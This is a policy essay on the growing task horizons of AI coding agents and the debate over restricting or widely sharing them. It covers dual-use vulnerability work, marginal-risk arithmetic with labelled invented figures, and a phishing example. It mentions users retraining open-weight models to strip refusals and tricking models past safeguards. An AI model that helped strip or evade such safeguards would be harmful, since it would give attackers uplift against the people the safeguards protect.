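# Ten-year growth in AI coding agents and how widely they can safely be shared

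## Coding agents, task horizons and degrees of access

A coding agent is an AI system that takes a user's description of a software goal, such as repairing a program or adding a feature, and works toward it over many steps, writing code, running commands and correcting its own errors until the code works. Several companies sell such agents to the public. The AI company Anthropic offers its model Claude Fable 5.2 to all users at $8 per million input tokens (fragments of words) and $40 per million output tokens, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

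The software tasks these agents can finish have quickly grown longer. In March 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, published *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. It gives METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeds about half the time at software tasks that take a human engineer around 12 hours, with a margin of error of 5 to 66 hours. METR's next major update came in November, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. By then, the best models had reached tasks that take a human about a working week, as Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*.

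An agent that can finish a day's skilled work is already on general sale. If the growth continues for even part of the next decade, it will be hard to decide what should be on general sale in 2036, because nobody can check some buyers' purposes and an agent that can repair software can also help someone break into it.

### One task, from request to repair

A coding agent consists of a model and a harness. The model produces text, including requests to use tools. The harness is an ordinary program that carries out those requests, such as opening files or running commands, and returns the output. Course slides from UT Austin give Claude Code as an example of a harness and Claude Fable 5 as an example of a model.

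Anthropic's developer documentation gives an example in which a programmer asks the agent to fix the failing tests for auth.ts, a file of login code. (Tests are short programs that check whether other code behaves as it should.) On the first turn, the model requests the command that runs the tests, and the harness runs it and returns output listing three failures. On the second turn, the model requests the contents of auth.ts and the test file. On the third, it edits auth.ts and has the harness run the tests again, and all three pass. The model then reports in one line that the bug is fixed, and the loop stops because this message contains no tool request.

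If a test had still failed, the error message would have gone back to the model for another attempt. Larger jobs take dozens of tool calls. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same cycle in Codex, the coding agent of Anthropic's rival OpenAI. Codex also has a tool for writing a plan and updating it as the work goes on. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls on one request and so fill its context window, the limited amount of text a model can take in at once. To make room, both companies' harnesses replace the older history with a summary.

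Retrying is cheap. Anthropic's sample program for fixing tests prints its cost when it finishes, which is about three cents in the illustration. The software developer Simon Willison thinks of coding agents as "brute force tools for finding solutions to coding problems". In *Designing agentic loops* (2025), he treats designing the loop as a skill in its own right, in which the user has to reduce the problem to a clear goal.

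How much an agent can affect depends on its tools. Claude Code can run any command its user could type, and Anthropic warns that users can undo its file edits but not its actions on remote systems such as databases. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) examined 177,436 tools that developers had published for agents by February 2026. Software development accounted for 67% of the tools and 90% of the downloads. Over 16 months, tools that change something in the outside world, rather than read or analyse data, rose from 27% to 65% of use.

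### Why the same skills serve repair and attack

A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider make it do something its owner never intended. To fix one, an engineer reads the code, suspects a weak spot, builds an input that should trigger it, and runs the program to see whether it does. An attacker does the same until the final step, when the engineer writes a patch and the attacker turns the input into an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to take data or control. The agent's loop suits either job because each has a clear test of success. Stein notes that in 2025 cyber spies were already exploiting general-purpose tools for running code.

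Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. It had not specifically trained the model to find and exploit flaws. That ability came with general gains in code, reasoning and autonomy, which also made the model better at patching flaws. If that holds for later models, a developer that wants to leave out the skill of exploiting flaws would have to give up much of the skill of repairing them too. Otherwise, it would have to try to control how people use the model.

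Misuse uplift is how much more an ill-intentioned user can achieve with an agent than without one. The agent may make attacks cheaper or easier, or enable attacks by people who previously lacked the expertise. Anthropic reports that the latest models have sharply reduced the cost, effort and expertise needed to find and exploit flaws. If a gang could break into 3 of every 100 companies it tried with ordinary tools, and 5 with an agent, the uplift would be two more break-ins per hundred attempts.

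Marginal risk is the risk an AI system adds beyond what existing tools, such as search engines and ordinary software, allow. Estimating it requires knowing how many such gangs there are, how much damage a break-in does, and what the gangs would use if this particular agent were unavailable. Their alternatives change every year, because last year's AI models become part of the existing tools. Two people can agree on every measurement and still disagree about marginal risk if one compares the new agent with a search engine and the other with an agent that anybody can already download.

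### What a time horizon measures

The most widely cited measure for comparing agents across years is METR's time horizon, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025). It is the length of task that an agent completes with a stated chance of success, usually 50% or 80%. Task length is measured by how long a human expert needs. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

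*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures an agent's time horizon. METR pays experienced professionals to do most of the tasks and times them. It then runs the agent six times on each task and fits a curve that gives the chance of success at each task length. The horizon is the length at which that chance is 50%. Success can vary widely among tasks of similar length. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A customer therefore can't infer much from the horizon about whether an agent can do a particular job unattended.

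The time horizon measures a task by how long it takes people, not by how long the agent runs. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent may finish a two-hour task in well under an hour. A long running time also doesn't imply a long time horizon, because a slow agent could spend a day on an easy problem. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) describes models that can work on their own for hours or even days, which refers to running time.

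The time horizon also doesn't measure the volume of work. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many workers could split them up. A long task is one that is hard to split, such as debugging a complex system in which each repair exposes the next fault. The time horizon is therefore a poor guide to the danger from a thief who wants a thousand simple break-ins, which require many cheap copies of a modest agent. It is more informative about a long intrusion into one well-defended network, where each step depends on the results of the last.

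"A day's skilled work" also somewhat overstates what the agents can do. METR times professionals who are new to each task, so their day's work is closer to a new hire's or a freelancer's than to that of an engineer who has known the code for years. The tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them, and METR has found that agents do worse on messier work.

Doubling time is the number of months the best models' time horizon takes to double. If the horizon today is H and the doubling time is d months, then after t months of steady growth it is H × 2^(t/d). A horizon of 8 hours that doubles every six months becomes 32 hours after one year and 128 after two. Kwa and colleagues put the doubling time at about seven months since 2019, and Faisal gives 3.6 months for the latest models. Kwa and colleagues attribute the growth mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes,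 together with gains in reasoning and tool use. These improvements bear directly on misuse because an intruder whose first attempt fails needs the same abilities.

### What a provider can know about its users

An actor of uncertain intent is a person, firm or government that uses an agent for a purpose the provider cannot verify. Most mean no harm. The obvious case is an anonymous customer with an email address and a payment card. A firm's purpose can be just as hard to verify, because a consultancy that tests its clients' defences with their permission sends much the same requests as a company that sells break-in tools. A foreign government may have one agency that guards the power grid and another that spies, and either could buy access through an ordinary business.

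The provider has the text of the requests and the details of the account. OpenAI gives the example of a request to find vulnerabilities in "my code", which could come before a responsible patch or a break-in. The provider sometimes has less information. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) says that the company may have less direct visibility into the user, the environment and the purpose of a request when customers reach a model through another company's platform. Bolin also mentions customers who have opted for zero data retention, which means that OpenAI does not store their data. Checking a user's passport does not show what they will do with the model's answer.

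Providers therefore rely on refusals, filters, monitoring and account bans to limit what users can get a model to do. OpenAI trains its models to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as stealing passwords, and runs automated monitors that look for suspicious activity. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes a filter that passes queries on some sensitive topics to a weaker model. It triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but some of the requests it passed on were harmless. OpenAI acknowledges that such restrictions have long hindered good-faith security work.

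### From internal use to published weights

A developer with a new model can choose among roughly five levels of access.

| Level | Who can use the model | What limits misuse | Can the developer reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | The developer's own staff | Company rules and security | Yes |
| Vetted partners | Organisations the developer selects | Selection, contracts, close contact | Yes, by ending a partner's access |
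| Verified customers | People and firms that pass identity checks | Identity checks, monitoring, some safeguards | Yes, by closing accounts |
| General sale with safeguards | Any paying user | Refusals, filters, monitoring, bans | Yes, by tightening safeguards or withdrawing the model |
| Published weights | Anyone with the hardware | The law, and any refusals that users leave in place | No |

Companies offer several levels of access at once. In April 2026 OpenAI was selling general models with safeguards to everyone while expanding a programme for thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams, with fewer refusals for security work. It initially limited an even more permissive model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers. Anthropic offers the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards and is open to all users, and as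 Claude Mythos 5.2, which goes to organisations that apply through verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences. Any answer about how widely coding agents can safely be shared in 2036 therefore has to specify the safeguards as well as the model.

At the first four levels, the model runs on computers that the developer or its business partners control, so the developer can cut off one user or all of them. For example, earlier Fable and Mythos models were taken off the market for a time because of government directives (Gangwar, 2026, *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics*). But withdrawal only prevents future use. An attacker who has already found a flaw with the agent's help still knows about it, and the programs the agent wrote keep running.

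The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, so that anyone with the hardware can run and modify it. The developer can take down the file but cannot delete the copies on other people's machines. It also cannot monitor requests to those copies or ban their users, who can retrain the model until it stops refusing requests. A company can therefore move from restricted access to published weights at any time, but cannot reverse the move. Theft has the same effect as publication, so even internal use is reversible only while the weights stay secure.

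No single company decides which models the public can get. In February 2026, OpenAI expected that many models with strong cyber skills, including some open-weight ones, would soon be widely available from different providers.

There are three camps on how widely to share coding agents. The first would restrict the strongest agents because it believes their capability is growing steeply. The second would share them widely because it believes greater capability leads to harm only slowly. The third favours staged release, in which vetted users get a new model first and wider groups get it later, while defences improve. The camps disagree about how steep the growth is, whether it will last, whether greater capability leads to harm, whether defence keeps up with attack, and whether anyone can limit access at all.

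## The case for restricting access because growth is steep

Mass killing requires both the desire and the ability to carry it out, and few people have ever had both. Those who would restrict the strongest agents argue that AI will soon give the ability to anyone who can pay. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made this case in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a more general version of the argument earlier, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019).

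### Amodei on ability and motive

Amodei asks what happens when AI models do whatever people want and anyone can "rent" a genius. Today, he argues, a person capable of releasing a plague is probably a molecular biologist with a doctorate, a promising career and a lot to lose. Such people seldom want to kill at random. A disturbed loner might want to, but lacks the skill and discipline. Exceptions include the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which killed 14 people with sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995. But even Aum, which had a trained virologist, failed when it tried to produce anthrax and Ebola.

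AI could break this link between skill and restraint. Amodei worries mainly that a model will guide an average person through a long process, fixing mistakes over weeks or months as technical support does, and less that it will reveal some secret fact. As he puts it, "renting a powerful AI gives intelligence to malicious (but otherwise average) people". The same ability to keep going after an error makes coding agents useful.

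Amodei thinks the best objection is that people who could carry out such an attack may not try. They might infect themselves, they would find it hard to target chosen victims, and most disturbed people may lack the patience for months of work. He would bet against an attack happening immediately once many people are able to carry one out. But he thinks the risk is serious when added up over millions of people and several years, because the motive "only has to materialize once".

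Amodei worries far more about biology than about software. He expects AI-led attacks to become the main kind of cyberattack, but he thinks they are much less likely to kill people than biological attacks, and he has some hope that defence can keep up. His argument therefore applies fully to coding agents only if the same model can also guide laboratory work. That is a real possibility for general-purpose models like Claude, but much less likely for a narrow programming tool.

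### Bostrom's urn of inventions

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn mostly white balls (beneficial inventions) and some grey ones (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody could put it back, because "We can invent but we cannot un-invent". His main example is an imaginary history in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Bostrom regards it as luck that real bombs require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce.

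Bostrom hypothesises that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation "extremely likely", unless the world leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, states cannot reliably stop every individual from committing a serious crime, no global body reliably settles high-stakes problems between states, and people have a wide range of motives. Some people, whom Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, would act to destroy civilisation even if they had to sacrifice a great deal. By devastation he means an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

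Wide access is dangerous because even if only a tiny fraction of people want to destroy a city, a large enough population with the means will almost certainly include some who do it. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million is beyond deterrence. At that rate, a product with a billion users would have over a thousand of them.

How dangerous a technology is depends on how much damage it can do as well as how easy it is to use. Bostrom imagines a team of five semi-skilled people who need a year to build one small nuclear device. Most cities would probably survive in that world. If the team could instead use that year to make a pathogen that kills billions after a single release, he thinks civilisation would probably last only a few years.

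Bostrom doesn't claim that the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it is unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), the economist Robin Hanson doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too much on governance.

### Limits on access and limits on development

Limits on access determine who may use a model or which of its functions they may use, while limits on development determine whether anyone builds it at all. A single company can restrict access to its own products, but limiting development achieves little unless rivals comply.

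In January, Amodei mainly wanted to limit access. He called stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", because other companies or authoritarian states would carry on. He did support one limit on development, which was to deny advanced chips to China. For companies in democracies, he proposed transparency laws and safeguards on models, with stricter rules later if the evidence warranted them. He also proposed better defences against pathogens. Anthropic runs classifiers, programs that detect and block output related to biological weapons. On some models they account for close to 5% of the total cost of serving users, and Amodei fears that competitors will save money by not using them.

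Safeguards of this kind restrict what customers can do with a model rather than which customers can use it. According to the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power*, the filter on Fable 5 covers cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation (training a smaller model on a larger one's output).

By June, Amodei wanted the law to require more. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he proposed that outside experts test every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block or reverse a release, much as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft. This would still limit access, since it applies to the release of a model that a company has already built.

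The proposal would not ban open-weight models. In July, dozens of technology companies, including OpenAI and Microsoft, asked the US government in an open letter to leave such models unrestricted. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) describes Anthropic as the most prominent holdout. Some critics accused Anthropic of wanting a ban to protect its business. Amodei replied in a statement for the company that it had never sought one and that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He wants all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, to go through the same mandatory tests.

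Amodei then changed his mind about development. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for AI companies to slow the growth of capabilities so that work on preventing risks could keep up. His November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, sets out principles for legislation, including a speed limit on AI that improves itself, according to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that Amodei wants the government to block the development of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety. It also reports that Anthropic has delayed pre-training, the first main stage of building a model, by at least six weeks for its next frontier model. CNN's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models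 to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) instead describes a pause in general release, which would limit access.

Bostrom rejects a general halt to technology as unrealistic and says it would itself be a catastrophe, but he favours holding back a few especially dangerous lines of research while speeding up protective ones. He suggests that a small number of closely monitored companies could offer DNA synthesis as a service, so that nobody would need to sell the machines to the public. AI companies face a similar choice between hosting a model and publishing its weights.

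Bostrom expects such restrictions to offer only partial and perhaps temporary protection. General protection would require strong global governance and extremely effective policing. As an example of such policing, he describes a world in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and AI checks the recordings for suspicious activity. He doesn't say whether the protection would justify these measures. But the example strengthens the case for restricting dangerous tools early, because identity checks on the buyers of one product are much less intrusive.

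### The argument in five premises

Neither author sets the argument out formally. Applied to coding agents, it has five premises:

1. Present agents give ill-intentioned users some uplift.
2. The capability of agents multiplies each year.
3. Some users mean harm.
4. Defences do not improve at the same rate.
5. Nobody can recall a model once its developer has published the weights.

If all five hold, a developer who can safely sell today's agent to everyone will have to offer a much stronger one to fewer people, and will have to decide this before publishing anything. How much smaller that group must be depends on the actual figures.

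### The largest safe user group

Suppose a society will tolerate a certain amount of harm each year from the misuse of an agent. The largest group that can have the agent without exceeding that amount, on average, is

N = H / (q × a × s × D)

where

- H is the tolerated yearly harm
- q is the share of users who are ill-intentioned
- a is the number of attempts each of them makes per year
- s is the chance that an attempt succeeds
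- D is the damage per success.

The denominator is the average yearly harm per user, counting the harmless majority. All the figures in the table are invented. In each row, H is $100 million, q is 1 in 100,000 and a is 1.

| Invented case | s | D | Average yearly harm per user | Largest safe group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker agent | 1% | $10 million | $1 | 100 million |
| Attacks succeed more often | 10% | $10 million | $10 | 10 million |
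| Attacks also do more damage | 10% | $1 billion | $1,000 | 100,000 |

Of the weaker agent's 100 million users, 1,000 mean harm. They make 1,000 attempts and succeed ten times, causing $100 million of damage in total. If the provider kept all 100 million users after the agent reached the bottom row's level, they would succeed 100 times a year and cause $100 billion of damage.

The safe group is a thousand times smaller in the bottom row than in the top row. If s × D doubled every year, the group would shrink that much in about ten years, and time horizons have grown faster than that since 2019. But time horizons measure the length of tasks, and s × D need not grow at the same rate. The chance of success cannot exceed 100%, so an increase from 1% can shrink the safe group by at most a factor of 100. Any further reduction has to come from more damage per success or more attempts.

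Defence matters just as much. Suppose better agents double s × D each year while defenders do nothing new. After ten years, the safe group falls from 100 million to about 98,000. If better defences also divide s × D by 1.5 each year, the group falls only to about 5.6 million, and if they divide it by two, it stays at 100 million. The argument therefore depends mainly on how fast harm per attempt grows after allowing for defence, and it requires both that capability grows and that defences lag behind.

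The other premises matter less. A tenfold error in the share of ill-intentioned users changes the answer tenfold, but if s × D doubled annually, it would change the answer as much in a little over three years. Present uplift affects the starting point. Strictly, only the harm that the agent adds should count. If attackers would succeed 0.8% of the time without it and 1% with it, the first row's safe group is 500 million. Released weights cannot be recalled, which does not enter the formula but affects how serious a mistake is, since only the provider of a hosted model can shrink the user group if the estimate turns out to be wrong.

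The same formula shows ways to enlarge the group without weakening the model. Vetting lowers q. If vetting cut the share of ill-intentioned users in the bottom row to 1 in 10 million, the safe group would grow from 100,000 to 10 million. Safeguards that block most harmful requests would lower s.

### Why averages can mislead

The top and bottom rows of the table both average $100 million of harm a year. In the top row, the harm comes from about ten moderate losses a year, which insurers could plan for. In the bottom row, most years have no loss, but about one year in ten has a loss of $1 billion. The chance of at least one such loss over a decade is about 65%.

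If one success would be an irreparable catastrophe, it makes little sense to average it with years that have none. A society might instead set a limit on the yearly chance of any success. When that chance is small, it is roughly N × q × a × s, so with the bottom row's figures, a limit of 1 in 1,000 per year would restrict the agent to about 1,000 users.

Nobody knows D in advance, which makes the average even less reliable. Bostrom considers a technology that lets an ordinary person kill at least a million people, and suggests the death toll might be about equally likely to be one million, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone alive. If the world population is about eight billion, the average is 1.8 billion deaths, and nearly nine-tenths of it comes from the worst case. This supports caution, but it also means the answer depends mostly on the possibility we understand least.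 A sceptic can fairly object that almost any technology would look unacceptable if we imagined a bad enough worst case.

The formula can also exaggerate the benefit of screening. It implies that halving the share of ill-intentioned users halves the expected harm. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut the risk of devastation from easily used weapons by perhaps only 5% or 10%. He reasons that the number of attackers needed to devastate civilisation could lie anywhere across several powers of ten. For example, if one attacker is enough and there are a thousand, removing 500 makes no difference.

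The average number of successful attacks also doesn't show whether they share a cause. Suppose 1,000 attackers each have a 1% chance of success per year. If their chances are independent, about ten succeed each year. But they may all depend on the same flaw in widely used software, or on one trick that defeats a model's safeguards. If such an opening appears in one year out of a hundred and lets all 1,000 succeed, the average is still ten per year, but there is an 82% chance of seeing no successful attack in 20 years.

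The motive to cause harm can also spread. Amodei notes that murderers seem to copy one another's methods, with serial killing more common in the 1970s and 1980s and mass shootings in later decades. Bostrom expects a first attack with a new weapon to give other people the idea. The share of users who mean harm could therefore jump just after an attack shows that the method works.

### Would the same reasoning have banned earlier tools?

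A cautious person in 2000 could have used much the same premises to argue for restricting search engines, which helped some criminals, improved quickly and spread too widely for anyone to recall. A similar case arose in AI in 2019, when OpenAI at first declared its language model GPT-2 too dangerous to release and Amodei, then its research director, insisted that the world needed time to prepare. *Mythical monster* (2026) notes that OpenAI released the model later that year, and that far more powerful ones have followed without catastrophe.

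One reply is that the premises alone do not justify a ban. Suppose a search engine gives an attacker a 0.01% chance of success and each success does $100,000 of damage. With the table's other figures, the safe group is a trillion people, far more than are alive, so there is no reason to restrict the search engine. These numbers are as invented as the others, but they show that the same argument can support leaving a tool unrestricted.

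Amodei adds that sceptics keep judging AI against standards that it then passes. In 2023, they said that models gave no more help with biological weapons than Google did. He writes that by the end of that year, models were more helpful than Google for some steps. The sceptics then said that models could not help with the whole process, but by mid-2025 Anthropic's measurements suggested that models might be doubling or tripling the chance of success in several relevant areas. This answers the claim that AI is just another search engine, but it is a weaker reply to the example of GPT-2, where the warning came years too early.

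Bostrom replies that past survival proves little, because people have avoided a black ball through luck rather than care. He is partly right. If a technology had a 10% chance of causing a disaster each year, the probability of 20 clean years would be about 12%. If the yearly chance were 0.1%, 20 clean years would be almost certain. A clean record is therefore strong evidence against frequent disasters but hardly any evidence against rare ones. But past luck is no reason to think that the next model is the dangerous one. Judging that requires estimates of s and D for the model itself, and the outside tests that Amodei proposed in June would be a way to start.

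## The case for wide access because capability becomes harm slowly

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they oppose most attempts to keep the technology in few hands. They gave their reasons in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, and have since defended them in a newsletter of the same name. They rank AI with electricity and the internet in importance, and call it "normal" because they think societies can handle it much as they handled those technologies, mainly through rules and defences where people use it.

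### Capability and power

Capability is what a system can do. Narayanan and Kapoor define power as the ability to modify one's environment. A coding agent may be able to write excellent payroll software, but it has no power over anyone's pay until a company connects it to a bank account. Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore let capability grow but limit power, for example by auditing and monitoring systems and giving each one only the access its task requires.

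They also divide the path from laboratory to society into stages, each with its own pace. Researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, people and firms adopt the products, and whole industries reorganise around them. Electric dynamos hardly showed up in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and working practices. Where mistakes could do serious harm, caution slows adoption further. The software company Epic built a tool for predicting sepsis that used, among other inputs, whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

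For these reasons they expect the large economic effects of AI to take decades. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they wrote that impacts would be gradual "even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly". They think neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's opinion of the thesis. A steep rise in time horizons therefore does not refute it.

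Misuse can begin without the years of purchasing and retraining that a hospital may need before an agent changes how it works, because a thief needs only an account. Harm from misuse will therefore come slowly only if attackers run into other obstacles. Narayanan and Kapoor concede in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". Their case on misuse depends instead on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability, and on how well society prepares.

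### Defences outside the model

Narayanan and Kapoor call their policy "resilience", meaning a system's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. They contrast it with nonproliferation, which uses licences, export controls or bans on open-weight models to limit how many actors can obtain powerful AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor want the main defences outside the model because a model seldom has information about what its output is for. Their example is phishing, in which a fraudster sends a message that tricks someone into giving up a password or other access. The fraudster scans social media, picks out employees who have revealed personal details, writes to each of them and uses the passwords they send back. None of these tasks is malicious in itself, and a request for a persuasive email looks the same whether it is for phishing or marketing. Narayanan and Kapoor think refusals deter casual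 attackers but will always be either too strict for honest users or too weak against determined attackers.

Supporters of wide access cite the internet's early history as their main precedent. Worms, programs that copy themselves between computers, caused billions of dollars in damage. People responded by paying those who reported flaws, improving browsers and operating systems, and testing and patching software more often. Nobody restricted access to computers. Fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of odd inputs until something breaks, have long found flaws on a scale no human could match. They were free to download and became standard defensive tools.

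They reason similarly about biological weapons, which worry Amodei most. An attacker has to buy materials, get specialised equipment and learn practical skills, and governments can screen orders and track dangerous materials whether or not AI gave the advice. This argument is persuasive where an attack requires a purchase that somebody can check, but an attack on software may not require one, so protection depends on thousands of organisations fixing their own systems. Narayanan and Kapoor say that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies will be at real risk. They want public money to fund AI-assisted testing of those systems and rewards for people who find flaws in them.

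They also acknowledge that the US government has done little of this. Resilience needs legislation, funding and cooperation among many agencies, whereas the president can act alone to restrict a few AI companies. This is a serious weakness in the case for wide access, because the benefits of openness arrive at once, while the defences meant to make it safe depend on governments that have so far not built them.

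### A fraud agent under the marginal-risk framework

How much danger a particular agent adds is partly an empirical question. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposes six steps for assessing marginal risk. The steps were written for open-weight models, but they also suit a hosted agent, such as one that writes convincing fraud messages.

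1. Identify the threat. The assessor specifies who the attackers are, what resources they have and how they would proceed. Here, a small gang gathers details from employees' public profiles and has the agent write each of them a personal message asking for a password.
2. Establish the existing risk. Gangs sent such messages long before language models, so the assessor needs to know how many people they deceived without one.
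3. List the existing defences. These include email filters, browser warnings about malicious sites, staff training and laws against fraud.
4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. The assessor compares the harm with and without the agent while those defences are in place. If filters catch a message just as often whoever wrote it, better prose may add little.
5. Ask how easily defenders could respond. Filters can improve, perhaps with the help of the same kind of model.
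6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, such as how fast models will improve, how cheap they will become and how quickly the gang will adapt.

Invented figures show how much the later steps can change the answer.

| Invented case | Messages a month | Share the filters stop | Share of readers deceived | Victims a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agent | 10,000 | 95% | 1% | 5 |
| Agent writes the messages | 10,000 | 95% | 3% | 15 |
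| Filters improve in response | 10,000 | 98% | 3% | 6 |
| Gang then sends ten times as many | 100,000 | 98% | 3% | 60 |

The agent's marginal risk is ten victims a month in the second row, one in the third and 55 in the fourth. It also depends on what tools the gang would have without the agent. If the gang could already download an open-weight model that deceives 2% of readers, it would have ten victims a month under the old filters, and the new agent would add five instead of ten.

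Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found six of the studies incomplete. Most did not show that open-weight models had made matters worse. But the framework does not always support release. When they applied it themselves, the marginal risk was low for automated searches for software flaws and considerable for fake sexual images of real people. Users could adapt open-weight image models to depict a particular person, often on an ordinary laptop or phone, and there was no good defence. They acknowledge that the framework can't settle a release decision alone, because it does not weigh benefits against risks and leaves out dangers that nobody has thought of.

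### What restriction would cost

Restriction gives power to whoever grants access. The developer of a closed model alone decides what counts as acceptable use, whereas Kapoor and colleagues point out that anyone can adapt an open-weight model to different rules. A market with few models is also fragile, because a weakness in one model exposes every product that depends on it, as happened when worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. If only a few companies have the strongest models, only their staff have the deep access that some safety research requires.

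Restricting access hurts smaller defenders most. A clinic can run an open-weight model on its own machines and keep its patient records there, which it can't do with a hosted agent. Narayanan and Kapoor add that if developers make their models useless for finding bugs, defenders lose the tool while motivated attackers train their own. A licence requirement likewise burdens toolmakers and their honest customers, because criminals ignore it.

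Nobody can yet name some of the benefits that would be lost. In the 1990s, the US government restricted exports of encryption software because criminals might use it to hide their messages, and it opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and executive action eventually undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. Narayanan and Kapoor also give an example on the other side, in which the public accepted wider FBI surveillance after terrorists began using dynamite.

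Their last objection is that controls would have to keep growing. AI has no physical bottleneck like enriched uranium for nuclear weapons, and they estimate that public models are at most a few months behind the best. Enforcing a lasting restriction could therefore mean licensing each release, controlling paid access and banning open-weight models. They ask supporters of restriction to say where the controls would end.

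In 2025 they advised policymakers to promote open-weight models "cautiously" as a source of competition and resilience. They have allies with other motives, including the companies that signed July's open letter to the US government. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* rejects their premise but suggests that their policies may be right anyway, because if AI really is exceptional, slowing down defenders while adversaries speed up would be especially dangerous.

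These drawbacks vary greatly with the kind of restriction. A ban on publishing weights would hurt the clinic, but most small firms could still use a hosted agent that required an identity check. In May, Narayanan and Kapoor themselves treated voluntary testing before release as a fairly mild measure that could give defenders time, and said that restricting access to advanced systems might help in the short run. But they oppose a standing government power to approve or block models, which is close to what Amodei proposed a month later.

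### Marginal risk many doublings later

A measurement of marginal risk can go out of date quickly. In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had automated the search for software flaws with open-weight models. Their low estimate of marginal risk assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, and that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically as models improved. By April 2026, Anthropic had a model so good at finding and exploiting flaws that the company gave access only to selected organisations. That model was closed, so it does not show that the 2024 judgement was wrong at the time. But if time horizons double every seven months, they grow about elevenfold in two years, so a judgement about older models is a poor guide to the risk from new ones.

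The fraud agent could also become a different kind of threat. A later version might talk with an employee for weeks, adjust when the employee hesitates, and then use the stolen password to move through the company's network. Only a small part of that attack would pass through email filters. The assessor would have to start again from the first step, because the table would no longer describe the threat.

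A moving baseline can also hide cumulative harm. If each of ten successive agents adds five victims a month to the total from the one before, no single release looks alarming, yet together they add 50 a month. The framework allows more than one baseline, so assessors can avoid this problem by also comparing each agent with a fixed point, such as the tools of 2024.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) keeps the marginal-risk test but says a comparison made at release doesn't settle how much harm may follow. Its example is the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1. The model's stronger reasoning makes misuse more practical if users can trick it into getting past its refusals, and further training can weaken its safeguards. The framework recommends defining what would trigger a new evaluation, but once the weights are public, a bad result could only be used to warn defenders.

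Kapoor and colleagues anticipated part of this, since their sixth step requires assessors to state how forecasts of capability and cost would change the result. Narayanan and Kapoor argue more broadly that nobody can calculate the risk from an agent that is still years away. Insurers can estimate the risk of car accidents from past ones, and poker players can calculate odds from the rules, but there is no record of AI catastrophes and no precise model of them. They therefore prefer policies that help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them turn out wrong, and they don't think a government should restrict people's freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people reject.

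This kind of uncertainty weakens confidence in open release too, since nobody can undo a release. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that restriction carries a hidden risk, because a society that relies on it may neglect other defences. A leak or a cheaper training method could then spread the capability to everyone while hospitals and power grids are still unprepared.

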